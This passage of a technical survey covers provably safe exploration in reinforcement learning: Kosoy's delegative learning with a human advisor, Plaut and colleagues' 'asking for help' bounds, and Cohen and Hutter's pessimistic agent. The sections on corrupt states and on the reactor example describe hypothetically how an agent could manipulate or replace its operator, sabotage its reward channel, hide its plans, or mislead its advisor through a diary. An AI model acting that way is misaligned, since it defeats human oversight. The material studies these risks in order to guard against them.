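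A more recent method, SOOPER, starts from a policy instead of a set of states. In one experiment in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, an agent learned to drive a remote-control racing car in a physics-based model, then continued learning on the real car. In a simulated task, an agent that saw only three greyscale images at a time had to swing up a pole on a cart while keeping the cart inside a marked region. SOOPER was the only method in the comparison that obeyed the limit throughout learning. These results suggest that safe exploration can work with camera images and real machinery when a reasonable model exists beforehand. But a cart that leaves its region can go back for another trial, so the tests measure whether an agent obeys a limit, not whether it survives a trap.

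### The Expanding Safety Envelope

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes extending this approach to general agents under the name Expanding Safety Envelope, a research direction that has not yet produced a theorem. The agent starts with a baseline policy it knows is safe or, more generally, with at least one known safe action in every state that such actions can reach. Exploring with these actions may reveal that others are safe, and exploring with those may reveal still more.

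Kosoy would then compare the agent's long-run performance with the best policy that uses only discoverable safe actions. In the earlier example of the safe action and the irreversible button, the benchmark is the safe action's 0.8 per step, so an agent that never presses the button has no regret, even if the button is good. If the agent can safely inspect the wiring, it can discover whether the button is good, and if it is, the benchmark rises to 1. This approach still doesn't cover the original two-button world, which has no known safe action at the first step.

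This benchmark makes a guarantee possible, but the guarantee is weak when the benchmark is low. An agent that can confirm only that standing still is safe can meet the benchmark by standing still forever. The guarantee's usefulness depends largely on how large the initial envelope is and how far observations can extend it.

Kosoy adds that under a rich prior the agent can discover new safe actions only approximately. The rover could certify B from a reading at A because its assumptions excluded a sudden drop between them. A prior over all computable environments doesn't exclude such a drop. Like the dogmatic priors, it includes worlds that give no reward forever once the agent enters B, and no reading at A can refute them.

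She suggests that a weaker guarantee may still be possible. At some point, the agent's beliefs may come close to a simpler prior under which it can discover safe actions step by step. From then on, its performance should have a lower bound that depends on how close its beliefs are to that prior. Suppose the agent gives 99.9% of its credence to a well-behaved class of worlds and 0.1% to everything else. Any policy's normalised expected reward is then at most 0.001 lower than it would be if the agent could rule out the other worlds. This limit covers the whole future, so it does not grow with each step. But it applies only to the average over all the worlds, and the agent may still lose everything in one of the other worlds.

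The agent could also try actions it has not confirmed as safe when the possible gain seems large enough. Kosoy expects that guaranteeing any sort of optimality for such an agent would be intractable.

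## Delegative reinforcement learning: handing risky choices to an advisor

The Expanding Safety Envelope starts from actions the agent already knows are safe, so someone has to supply that knowledge. Kosoy argues that people often have it but can't easily write it down, because it is complex and partly intuitive. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent gets this knowledge by passing some decisions to an advisor, such as a human operator, and watching what the advisor does.

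At each step, the agent sees the current state and either takes an ordinary action or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor takes one of the same actions, which affects the environment just as it would if the agent had taken it. The agent then observes the advisor's action and the new state. The advisor gives no reasons and does not intervene when the agent acts alone. This describes a pilot and an autopilot that share one set of controls, but not a cook and a robot arm working side by side, because they have different actions and act at the same time.

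An agent that always delegated to a careful advisor would avoid traps but never do better than the advisor. To do better, it has to learn when it can safely act alone.

### From a nearly rational advisor to a sane one

The setting goes back to Clouse's 1996 doctoral dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. Kosoy cites a 1997 technical report with the same title, which called the setting "ask for help". As far as she knew, nobody had proved a regret bound for it.

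Her first result was *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The agent knows neither the environment nor the rewards, while the advisor knows both. The result covers general environments, in which the whole history can matter, but it requires the advisor to be nearly rational. With a discount factor of $\gamma = e^{-1/t}$, $t$ sets the length of the horizon. The probability that a suitable advisor takes an action is roughly proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, where $L$ is the share of the total value that the action loses. $\beta$ measures how rational the advisor is, and it must grow faster than $t^{2/3}$.

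Kosoy's example has three actions. The first leads to a trap with reward 0 forever, the second gives 0 for one step, and the third gives 1. Suppose $t$ is 1,000 and $\beta$ is 200. The first action loses all the value, so the advisor takes it with a probability of about $10^{-87}$. The second loses only a thousandth of the value, so the advisor takes it 82% as often as the third. Working alone, the advisor earns about 0.55 per step. The agent watches which action the advisor prefers and takes that action itself, so its average reward approaches 1 as $t$ grows.

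The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing the loss from delegating against the loss from acting alone. Each delegation loses about $1/\beta$, because the advisor rarely takes an action that loses much more than that. The agent acts alone when it expects to lose less than $t^{-1/3}/\beta$, which adds up to at most about $t^{2/3}/\beta$ over $t$ steps. With this threshold it delegates about $t^{2/3}$ times, for a total loss that is also about $t^{2/3}/\beta$. Both losses vanish only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$.

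Kosoy called this requirement unrealistically strong, and in October 2017 she replaced it with a much weaker one. The advisor now only has to stay out of traps and sometimes take a nearly optimal action, but the agent must see its own rewards and the environment must be a finite MDP. Her bound on regret over $n$ steps also became slightly worse, growing as $n^{3/4}$ instead of $n^{2/3}$.

### The 2019 theorem

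Kosoy's 2019 paper states the result for $N \geq 2$ hypotheses that share finite sets of states and actions, a starting state and a reward function. Each hypothesis combines a table of transition probabilities with an advisor policy, which gives the probability that the advisor takes each action in each state. The agent is therefore uncertain about both the environment and the advisor, but one of the hypotheses is true.

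Under every hypothesis, the advisor must be "$\varepsilon$-sane", which means that in every state:

1. The advisor takes only actions that do not enter a trap, so $Q^0(s,a) = V^0(s)$ for each of them.
2. With probability greater than $\varepsilon$, the advisor takes a particular action that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

Then, for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1, there is a policy whose normalised regret under each hypothesis is less than

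$$C\,\Big(N^6 \,\ln N\,\big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}+A\big)(\tau+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

Here $C$ is a universal constant, $A$ is the number of actions, and $\tau$ is the average over the hypotheses of the slope of $V$, which gave the loss from a non-fatal error in the pit example. The bound goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so a single method learns every environment in the class, even if some contain traps.

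Learning may be very slow. The bound falls by a factor of ten only when the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, becomes 10,000 times longer. Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, this requires a horizon of more than about 55 million steps, even if $C$ is 1.

Kosoy also shows that, with high probability, the number of decisions the agent delegates grows no faster than $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. With a horizon 10,000 times longer, the agent therefore delegates only about ten times as many decisions, so the advisor handles a shrinking share of them.

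A sane advisor may still be incompetent. In a bandit problem every arm is safe, so an advisor who picks between two arms by flipping a coin is $\varepsilon$-sane for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would do no better than the coin-flipping policy in the earlier bandit example. To meet the bound, the agent must learn from its rewards which arm is better.

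### How the agent decides when to delegate

Kosoy proves the theorem by constructing an algorithm. It starts with equal weights on all the hypotheses and has two settings, a probability threshold $\eta$ and an interval length $T$. It works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, as in ordinary posterior sampling.
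2. At each step, it looks up what the best policy for that hypothesis would do in the current state.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis that still has weight. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it. If even one hypothesis gives the advisor no chance of taking it, the agent delegates.
4. It updates the weights on the new state and, after a delegation, on the advisor's action too.
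5. It discards every hypothesis whose weight is now below $\eta$ and rescales the rest.
6. If it has discarded the hypothesis it drew, it takes any action that passes the check in step 3 until the interval ends, and delegates whenever there is none.

The check in step 3 uses the agent's beliefs about the advisor, so the agent can run it without delegating. The agent can take an action it has never seen the advisor take, as long as every remaining hypothesis allows for it. Kosoy's regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses. She notes that regret would depend on the number of states if the agent first had to see the advisor act in exactly the same state.

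Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take small risks. Otherwise, it could have to delegate whenever an action would be fatal under some hypothesis, even one with a weight of one in a trillion. But the agent may discard the true hypothesis.

### Buttons with an advisor

In the two-button world, an advisor who never enters a trap presses A in environment 1 and B in environment 2. The agent gives each combination of environment and advisor a weight of 1/2. Suppose it samples environment 1 and considers pressing A. The advisor would never press A in environment 2, so the agent delegates. If the advisor presses A, the weight of environment 2 falls to zero. The advisor also presses the right button in either environment, so the regret is zero in both. No policy can achieve this without an advisor.

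In Kosoy's own version, the agent chooses repeatedly. One action keeps it in a state with reward 1, and the other traps it forever in a state with reward 0. After delegating one choice to the advisor, the agent knows which action is safe and can take it without help from then on.

Learning takes longer if the advisor is indecisive. Suppose the agent has three unlabelled buttons. One leads to a trap, one does nothing, and one gives a reward of 1 per press. The advisor avoids the trap but presses the rewarding button only one time in ten, and otherwise presses the useless one. Once the agent has seen the advisor press the useless button, it knows that one of the other two gives the reward and the other leads to the trap. It can't test either safely, so it has to delegate until the advisor presses the rewarding button.

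This takes ten delegations on average, and the nine useless presses lose nine units of reward (ignoring any steps the agent spends waiting for an interval to end). If the advisor never pressed the rewarding button, the agent could never identify it. The second condition of $\varepsilon$-sanity excludes this case.

### Why the proof works

As long as the true hypothesis keeps some weight, the agent takes only actions that the real advisor might take. None of these enters a trap, and neither do the advisor's own actions when the agent delegates. The agent can therefore enter a trap only if it discards the true hypothesis. Each hypothesis it discards has at most an $\eta$ chance of being the true one, and it discards at most $N-1$ hypotheses.

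The number of delegations is limited because the agent learns from each one. When the agent delegates because it is unsure whether an action is safe, hypotheses with a combined weight of at least $\eta$ assign the advisor a probability above $\varepsilon$ of taking that action, and others with a combined weight of at least $\eta$ assign it probability zero. Seeing what the advisor does reduces the entropy of the agent's beliefs, on average, by at least an amount of order $\eta\varepsilon$. With $N$ hypotheses, the entropy starts at $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$. For ten hypotheses, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the explicit form of this bound gives about 6,000.

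The agent also learns from rewards when it follows the policy for the wrong hypothesis. If it expects the same rewards whichever hypothesis is true, that policy is already optimal. Otherwise, the rewards give the agent information about which hypothesis is true, so it can't keep performing badly without learning from them.

Kosoy's bound on the average regret over the hypotheses is a constant times the sum of four terms:

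| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| $\eta N$ | The agent may discard the true hypothesis |
| $\tau/T$ | The agent may change plans at the start of each interval |
| $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\,T\ln N/\eta}$ | The agent follows policies for wrong hypotheses |
| $(1-\gamma)\,T\ln N\,(1/\varepsilon + A)/\eta^2$ | The advisor may choose poorly when the agent delegates |

A smaller $\eta$ makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis but requires it to delegate more. Longer intervals reduce the number of changes of plan but make the agent follow each wrong hypothesis for longer. If $\eta$ shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, all four terms shrink as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. Turning the average into a bound for each hypothesis adds another factor of $N$.

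Because $\eta$ and $T$ depend on $\gamma$, the algorithm is not "anytime", meaning that no single choice of settings works for every horizon. With a fixed $\eta$, the agent may have a fixed chance of entering a trap. If that chance is 1% and the trap gives no reward, the agent loses on average about 1% of the attainable reward over any long run, so its regret grows in proportion to the length of the run. In a bandit problem, a designer could restart the algorithm with new settings each time the horizon doubled, but a restart cannot undo a trap, so an agent with a longer horizon has to be more cautious from the first step.

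### Corrupt states

Watching the advisor helps only while the advisor and the channel to the agent remain reliable. Kosoy calls a state corrupt if either is no longer reliable. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists sabotaging the channel, manipulating the operator, and replacing the operator with someone or something else as examples. If a corrupted reward channel reported a reward of 1 at every step, an agent that trusted it would have reason to stay in the corrupt state.

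In the October 2017 version, Kosoy extends the guarantee to environments with corrupt states by treating these states as traps. The proof merges all the corrupt states of each hypothesis into a single state that gives a reward of 0 and has no exit. This works under four conditions:

- The agent starts in an uncorrupted state.
- The advisor never takes an action that could lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one.
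- Some nearly optimal action also avoids corruption.
- All the hypotheses agree about the reward for any history that leaves the agent uncorrupted under each of them.

An advisor who is otherwise sane is then $\varepsilon$-sane in the merged environment, and the same regret bound applies. The agent avoids corrupt states because the advisor would never enter them, so it doesn't need to recognise false rewards.

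Kosoy left this result out of the 2019 paper for lack of space, according to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she was a research associate. MIRI adds that the general protection from traps also covers harmful changes the agent could make to itself. This follows only if the hypotheses describe such changes as actions with consequences, the way they describe any other trap.

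The first treatment of corruption had required the advisor to behave as if the agent would act as badly as possible after any corruption. Kosoy considered this requirement much too strong in general, since by then the agent might have learned enough to detect the problem and continue alone. Later in 2017, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* gave a more general definition, which includes the case of an advisor whose behaviour becomes arbitrary in corrupt states.

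A sharp division between corrupt and uncorrupted states is still unrealistic. An operator's excess trust in the agent may grow slightly each week, without any single step that a sane advisor would refuse. Kosoy concedes that the model is extremely simplified if corruption is gradual and the advisor avoids most but not all of it.

### How can the advisor know what is safe?

The theorem assumes that the advisor avoids every trap in the true environment. Some assumption like this is necessary, because no policy can guarantee low regret in the two-button world if neither the agent nor the advisor knows which button is good. But a human advisor has incomplete knowledge of the environment, and so may not avoid every trap.

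*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by measuring performance against the advisor's beliefs. Suppose an operator is 90% sure that button A is good, and the agent considers the operator's beliefs well calibrated. The agent then does nearly as well as the best policy under those beliefs, which is to press A and has an expected reward of 90% of the maximum. The agent may still press the wrong button, but from the operator's point of view, there was no better option than to build it. Kosoy thinks the same interpretation would suit sane advisors, but the 2019 theorem does not cover this interpretation, which would require environments with hidden states, such as POMDPs.

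This answer doesn't help if the agent's own actions put the advisor in an unfamiliar situation. In a discussion of Kosoy's 2018 agenda, a critic asked her to imagine an agent that is halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it delegates to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. The advisor may act sensibly when left alone, but can't tell which of the next actions is safe.

Kosoy related this to the fact that people act on their thoughts as well as on what they see. Even an agent that behaved exactly like the advisor would keep its half-finished plan hidden, so the advisor couldn't take over and continue it. She proposed that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, which the agent would observe. An agent that imitates the advisor would then have to keep the diary too. The advisor would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, so the agent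 would not build one without first writing such an explanation.

The critic replied that this amounts to requiring transparency. Kosoy accepted this description, but thought it notable that delegation itself would produce the transparency, without a separate technique. The argument is plausible for an agent that can recognise what the advisor would consider an adequate explanation. But Kosoy offered it as an idea that still needed formal analysis. It also depends on diary entries having no side effects on the world, although a misleading entry could persuade the advisor to do something harmful.

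### From safe steps to safe plans

Under the theorem's assumptions, a plan made of safe steps is itself safe. If an action does not enter a trap, the average long-run value of the states it leads to equals the value of the current state, so any number of such actions leaves the expected long-run value unchanged. This requires each action to lose no expected value at all, because even small risks accumulate over many steps.

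In more general environments, tiny losses that look harmless can add up to a large one. Kosoy constructed an example with three actions, $a$, $b$ and "commit", and no reward until the agent commits. If it commits after 1,000 steps, it receives rewards at a fixed rate for the next 1,000 steps and none after that. In one possible world, the rate is the share of earlier steps on which it chose $a$, and in the other, the share on which it chose $b$.

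Choosing $b$ once in the first world loses only one unit of reward, so an advisor that chooses between $a$ and $b$ by coin flip at every step can still count as sane. Before it commits, the agent sees the same advisor behaviour in both worlds and receives no rewards that distinguish them. After it commits, it learns which choice was better, but it can't go back. Always choosing the right action would earn 1,000, while coin flips earn 500 on average, and no policy does better than 500 in both worlds.

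A fixed finite MDP avoids the problem because its states cannot record an unlimited count of past choices. Kosoy considered also forbidding the advisor from taking actions that cause small losses much later, but thought this might be too strict. The example limits guarantees based on one action at a time, because an advisor may see nothing wrong with any single step of a long plan and still fail to notice that the whole plan is bad.

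### Advisors who are not always safe

Standard delegation also fails when waiting is dangerous. Suppose a catastrophe may happen at any step until someone prevents it. Every wasted step then reduces long-run value, so a sane advisor would have to act optimally from the start. Such an advisor could prevent the catastrophe without the agent.

In November 2017, Kosoy introduced a variant that divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous and safe ones. In dangerous states, the advisor may lose long-run value at a small rate $\delta$ per step. In safe states, which the agent reaches by dealing with the threat, the advisor must still be sane.

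In her example, each candidate plan is a string of $n$ binary digits. Only one plan prevents the catastrophe, and carrying out any other is fatal. The advisor can recognise the right plan but can search for it only by adding and deleting digits at random. Suppose $n$ is 40 and the chance of catastrophe is $1/n^5$ per step, or about one in 100 million. There are over a trillion possible strings, so the catastrophe will almost certainly happen before the advisor finds the right one. An agent that knew the right plan could write and execute it in about 40 steps, with a total risk of about four in ten million.

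The learning agent knows the candidates but not which one is right. It writes one out and delegates to see whether the advisor carries it out or deletes digits. Kosoy proves that as $n$ grows, with a suitably lengthening horizon, the agent's chance of catastrophe goes to zero while the advisor's goes to 1. The bound on the agent's chance shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so the guarantee is weak at $n = 40$. But the example shows how an agent can protect an advisor from a danger the advisor can't handle alone. It also partly answers the reactor objection, since the advisor only has to recognise a good plan, not invent one. Even that may be too hard if the plan relies on science the advisor doesn't know.

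Kosoy also suggested requiring the agent to behave much as the advisor might. This applies the limit on optimisation power from her account of effective reversibility, using the advisor's policy as the baseline.

In 2021 she proposed combining this limit with forecasts. A person working on a task regularly estimates their chances of success and failure over various periods if they continue without help. The agent learns how the person acts and how their forecasts change afterwards. It can then sample, say, five courses of action that the person might take over the next hour and choose the one it expects to lead to the best forecasts. If the person has at most a 1% chance of disaster in that hour, the agent's choice has at most about a 5% chance, even if it always picks the most dangerous of the five. The agent leaves the decision to the person unless the expected improvement outweighs the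 added risk.

The forecasts matter because limiting each hour's risk is not enough for a long plan. At 5% per hour, disaster would be almost certain within 100 hours. The agent therefore also has to consider how each hour affects the person's estimated chance of eventual success. The aim is only for the agent to be no more likely to cause failure than the person working alone, so the person no longer has to avoid every trap. But the person's forecasts have to be well calibrated, which is hard to check for a disaster that has never happened.

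## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's delegating agent works from an explicit list of hypotheses about an environment with finitely many states. Doctors and drivers have no such list, and they rarely face exactly the same situation twice. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of similarity instead, and asks an advisor (the "mentor") for help when a situation is too different from those in which it has seen the advisor act.

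### Multiplying the chances of survival

In each round, the agent sees an input $x_t$, such as an X-ray, and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks an advisor for help. If it asks, it learns which action the advisor would take and takes that one. The payoff $p_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds, whether or not the risks are independent.

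Most learning theory adds up payoffs and requires only that the average loss per round go to zero. Suppose each of 10,000 rounds carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The average payoff is 0.99, which looks good, but the chance of surviving all the rounds is about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. If each of $T$ rounds carries a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$, the average loss goes to zero as $T$ grows, but catastrophe becomes almost certain.

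A sum can also give the same score to very different prospects:

| Payoffs over 1,000 rounds | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 in every round | 999 | 0.368 |
| 1 in 999 rounds, 0 in one | 999 | 0 |
| 0.99999 in every round | 999.99 | 0.990 |
| 1 in 999 rounds, 0.99 in one | 999.99 | 0.990 |

In the last two rows the total loss is only 0.01, and the products are almost equal. Adding payoffs is therefore harmless if the total loss goes to zero and not just the average. Plaut and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for both the sum and the product. Their main measure of regret compares the agent with the advisor, whose policy is $\pi^m$:

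$$\log\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \log\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The logarithms matter when the advisor also takes risks. An advisor who takes a 0.1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds survives with a probability of about 0.00005, and an agent that takes twice that risk survives with a probability of about two in a billion. These probabilities differ by a tiny amount, but their natural logarithms differ by about 10.

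Zero regret means only that the agent is as safe as the advisor. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need an advisor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid an application if no such advisor exists.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the advisor's answers. It should become self-sufficient, so the number of queries has to grow more slowly than $T$.

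### Too many separate dangers

No algorithm can achieve both goals in general. The proof uses two actions and inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one action carries no risk, while the risk of the other rises from zero at the edges to a peak in the middle. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict which is safe in the next, so it has to ask about each section separately.

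Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks for help 100 times. It never asks in at least 99% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. If the risk changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. After half a million wrong actions, the agent's chance of survival is about four in a million, whereas the advisor would certainly have survived.

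If the number of queries grows more slowly than $T$, the proof can choose to have many more sections than queries but far fewer sections than rounds. The agent's worst-case chance of survival then goes to zero as $T$ grows.

This argument needs more and more independent sections as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by limiting how varied the advisor's possible policies are, using two standard measures from learning theory. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) of a class of two-action policies is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies produce every combination of actions. For example, one class contains the policies that refer X-ray spots above some size to a specialist and ignore the rest. Some of these policies refer a given spot and others ignore it, but none refers the smaller of two spots and ignores the larger, so the VC dimension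 is 1. In the proof above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner by choosing each input in turn. It is infinite for the referral policies, because the adversary can keep choosing a size halfway between the largest spot known to be harmless and the smallest known to need referral. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must therefore also be "$\sigma$-smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform draw. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the next input has at most a 1% chance of falling in a gap that covers a thousandth of the range.

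### Local generalisation

The agent must also be able to apply an answer about one input to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. For some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$, it requires

$$\big|\,p_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - p_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\,\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The left side is the change in safety if the agent faces $x$ but copies what the advisor did at $x'$. Suppose the advisor ignored a 3 mm spot and the agent now sees a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If $L$ is 0.1 per millimetre, ignoring the new spot adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

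If the danger jumped at 3 mm, size in millimetres would be the wrong measure of similarity. A better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this encoding or the value of $L$, but it must be able to compute the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant earlier one. Without the assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

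### The algorithm and its guarantee

The algorithm uses Hedge, a standard method that assigns a weight to each policy on a finite list. The list has to contain a close approximation to every policy the advisor might have. In each round:

1. With a small probability, the agent asks the advisor regardless of the input. It then lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks up the action that this policy proposes.
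3. It searches its record of unfamiliar inputs for those where the advisor chose the proposed action. If even the nearest is too far away, it asks, follows the advisor and adds the answer to the record.
4. If one is close enough, it takes the proposed action.

Suppose the record contains "ignore" at 3 mm and "refer" at 6 mm, and the agent tolerates a distance of 0.5 mm. If Hedge proposes ignoring a spot of 5.8 mm, the agent asks the advisor. The advisor referred the only similar spot in the record, so the record gives no evidence that ignoring the new one is safe.

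Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. For a million rounds with inputs between 0 and 1, the theorem's settings make the agent ask for help at random in one out of ten rounds and tolerate a distance of 0.0001. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. With $L = 1$, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so together they add at most about 0.01.

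In general, the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both go to zero as $T$ grows. The rates depend on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The table again ignores logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | Total regret | Share of rounds with a query | Increase in $T$ that cuts this share tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{-1/3}$ | $T^{-1/6}$ | A million times |
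| 2 | $T^{-1/5}$ | $T^{-1/10}$ | Ten billion times |
| 10 | $T^{-1/21}$ | $T^{-1/42}$ | $10^{42}$ times |

With ten dimensions, an agent would in practice never become self-sufficient at this rate. Computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm has to update every policy on its list. For a million rounds, one dimension and a VC dimension of 5, the bound on the list's length is about $10^{28}$ policies.

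The total risk is smaller for longer runs because the designer chooses stricter settings at the start, not because the risk falls as a run goes on. Plaut and colleagues say that restarting with a doubled horizon removes the need to know $T$ in advance, but as with Kosoy's algorithm, a restart cannot undo earlier harm. The bounds for all the phases add up to a fixed amount, which is small only if the first phase is long.

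### From survival to reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe and achieve nothing else. The paper ends by asking whether an agent can also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets, while asking for help less and less often. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that it can, even with infinitely many states, under these conditions:

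- The advisor follows a fixed policy from a class the agent knows.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the distribution of the next state is always $\sigma$-smooth.
- Transitions satisfy local generalisation. If the agent copies in state $s$ what the advisor did in $s'$, the probability that the next state lies in any given set changes by at most $L$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$.

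Regret and the number of queries then both grow no faster than $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, apart from logarithmic and constant factors. With ten dimensions, the run must become $10^{22}$ times longer for the bound on regret per step to fall tenfold. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

Regret here is the advisor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when each starts from the same state and acts alone. Because this compares the agent with the advisor rather than with the best possible policy, an agent that copies an overcautious advisor has zero regret, however much reward both miss.

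The proof splits regret into two parts. Let $s^m_t$ be the states the advisor would visit and $s_t$ and $a_t$ the agent's states and actions. Adding and subtracting the reward for the advisor's actions in the agent's states gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t)) - r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\big]}_{\text{state-based regret}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{action-based regret}}.$$

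In the two-button world, suppose the advisor would press the right button and the agent presses the wrong one. Over 1,000 steps, the action-based regret is 1, because the agent's action is worse than the advisor's only at the first step. After that, even the advisor would earn nothing from the agent's position. The other 999 units are state-based regret, which is left out when the agent is judged only from its present position.

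The action-based part is at most the number of the agent's mistakes, since the reward for a single step is at most 1. For the state-based part, the proof uses the survival result again. The algorithm never observes the payoffs, so they don't affect its behaviour, and the survival bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof can therefore use payoffs that represent transition probabilities. If the total survival regret, measured as a sum, is at most $R$, the state-based regret is at most $TR$. With $R = 0.001$ and $T = 10{,}000$ steps, this bound is 10 units of reward. $R$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, so $TR$ grows more slowly than $T$.

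### Acting on the worst credible hypothesis

A Bayesian agent can be cautious without measuring distances. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent with a prior over a countable class of environments, which may depend on the whole history. At each step it ranks the environments by their current weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case among them:

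$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t),$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ is the set it kept.

In the earlier example of the safe action and the irreversible button, a Bayes-optimal agent that was 90% sure the button was good pressed it. A pessimistic agent with the same beliefs and $\beta = 0.95$ keeps both hypotheses. In the worst case the button gives nothing, so the agent takes the safe action. With $\beta = 0.85$, it keeps only the hypothesis that the button is good, so it presses the button.

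Such an agent explores little, so it needs an advisor. At each step it draws an environment and a model of the advisor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value of following that advisor in that environment. It defers to the real advisor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually has at least as much value as the advisor's, measured from the agent's current position, and that the probability of the agent deferring to the advisor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the advisor. In one example, the advisor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 1/2, and the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

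Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. With high probability, the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action; only the advisor might. The designers do not have to describe $E$ or even think of it.

The proof compares the true environment $\mu$ with a twin $\mu_E$, which behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until then no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin's weight stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true environment's weight. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin is always among the hypotheses the agent keeps, and causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors use a similar twin to keep an agent following a foolish policy, but here the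 twin stops the agent from being the first to cause $E$.

If $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment, the chance that the guarantee fails is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Suppose $w(\mu)$ is 0.5 and $c_E$ is 0.001. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, $\beta$ must be at least 0.999995. If the true environment instead has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, $1-\beta$ must be at most about $10^{-35}$. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the advisor alone act for a period first can raise the true environment's weight. But for any fixed $\beta$, the bound doesn't cover events whose twins have too little weight.

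Caution also means missing opportunities. The theorem applies to any unprecedented event, including the first cure for a disease as well as the first disaster. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments in which always planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Their agent is intractable except with very simple hypothesis classes, and they give no bound on how long it takes to match the advisor or how often it defers before then.

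### Four guarantees compared

| Result | Environments covered | What the advisor must do | What is guaranteed | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, delegation | A finite list of MDPs with finitely many states | Avoid every trap and sometimes act optimally | Regret against the best policy goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1 | With high probability, of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ |
| Plaut and colleagues, survival | Rounds with local generalisation, smooth if only the VC dimension is finite | Follow one policy from a learnable class and never face certain catastrophe | The chance of survival approaches the advisor's | About $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ |
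| Plaut and colleagues, reward | MDPs with traps and possibly infinitely many states, with the same restrictions | Follow one policy from a learnable class | Average reward at least approaches the advisor's | About $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Cohen and Hutter, pessimism | Any countable class that contains the true environment, if true rewards stay above some positive minimum | Follow a policy from a countable class and, for safety, never cause the event | Value from the present position at least approaches the advisor's, and the agent probably causes no unprecedented event | The probability of asking goes to zero, at no stated rate |

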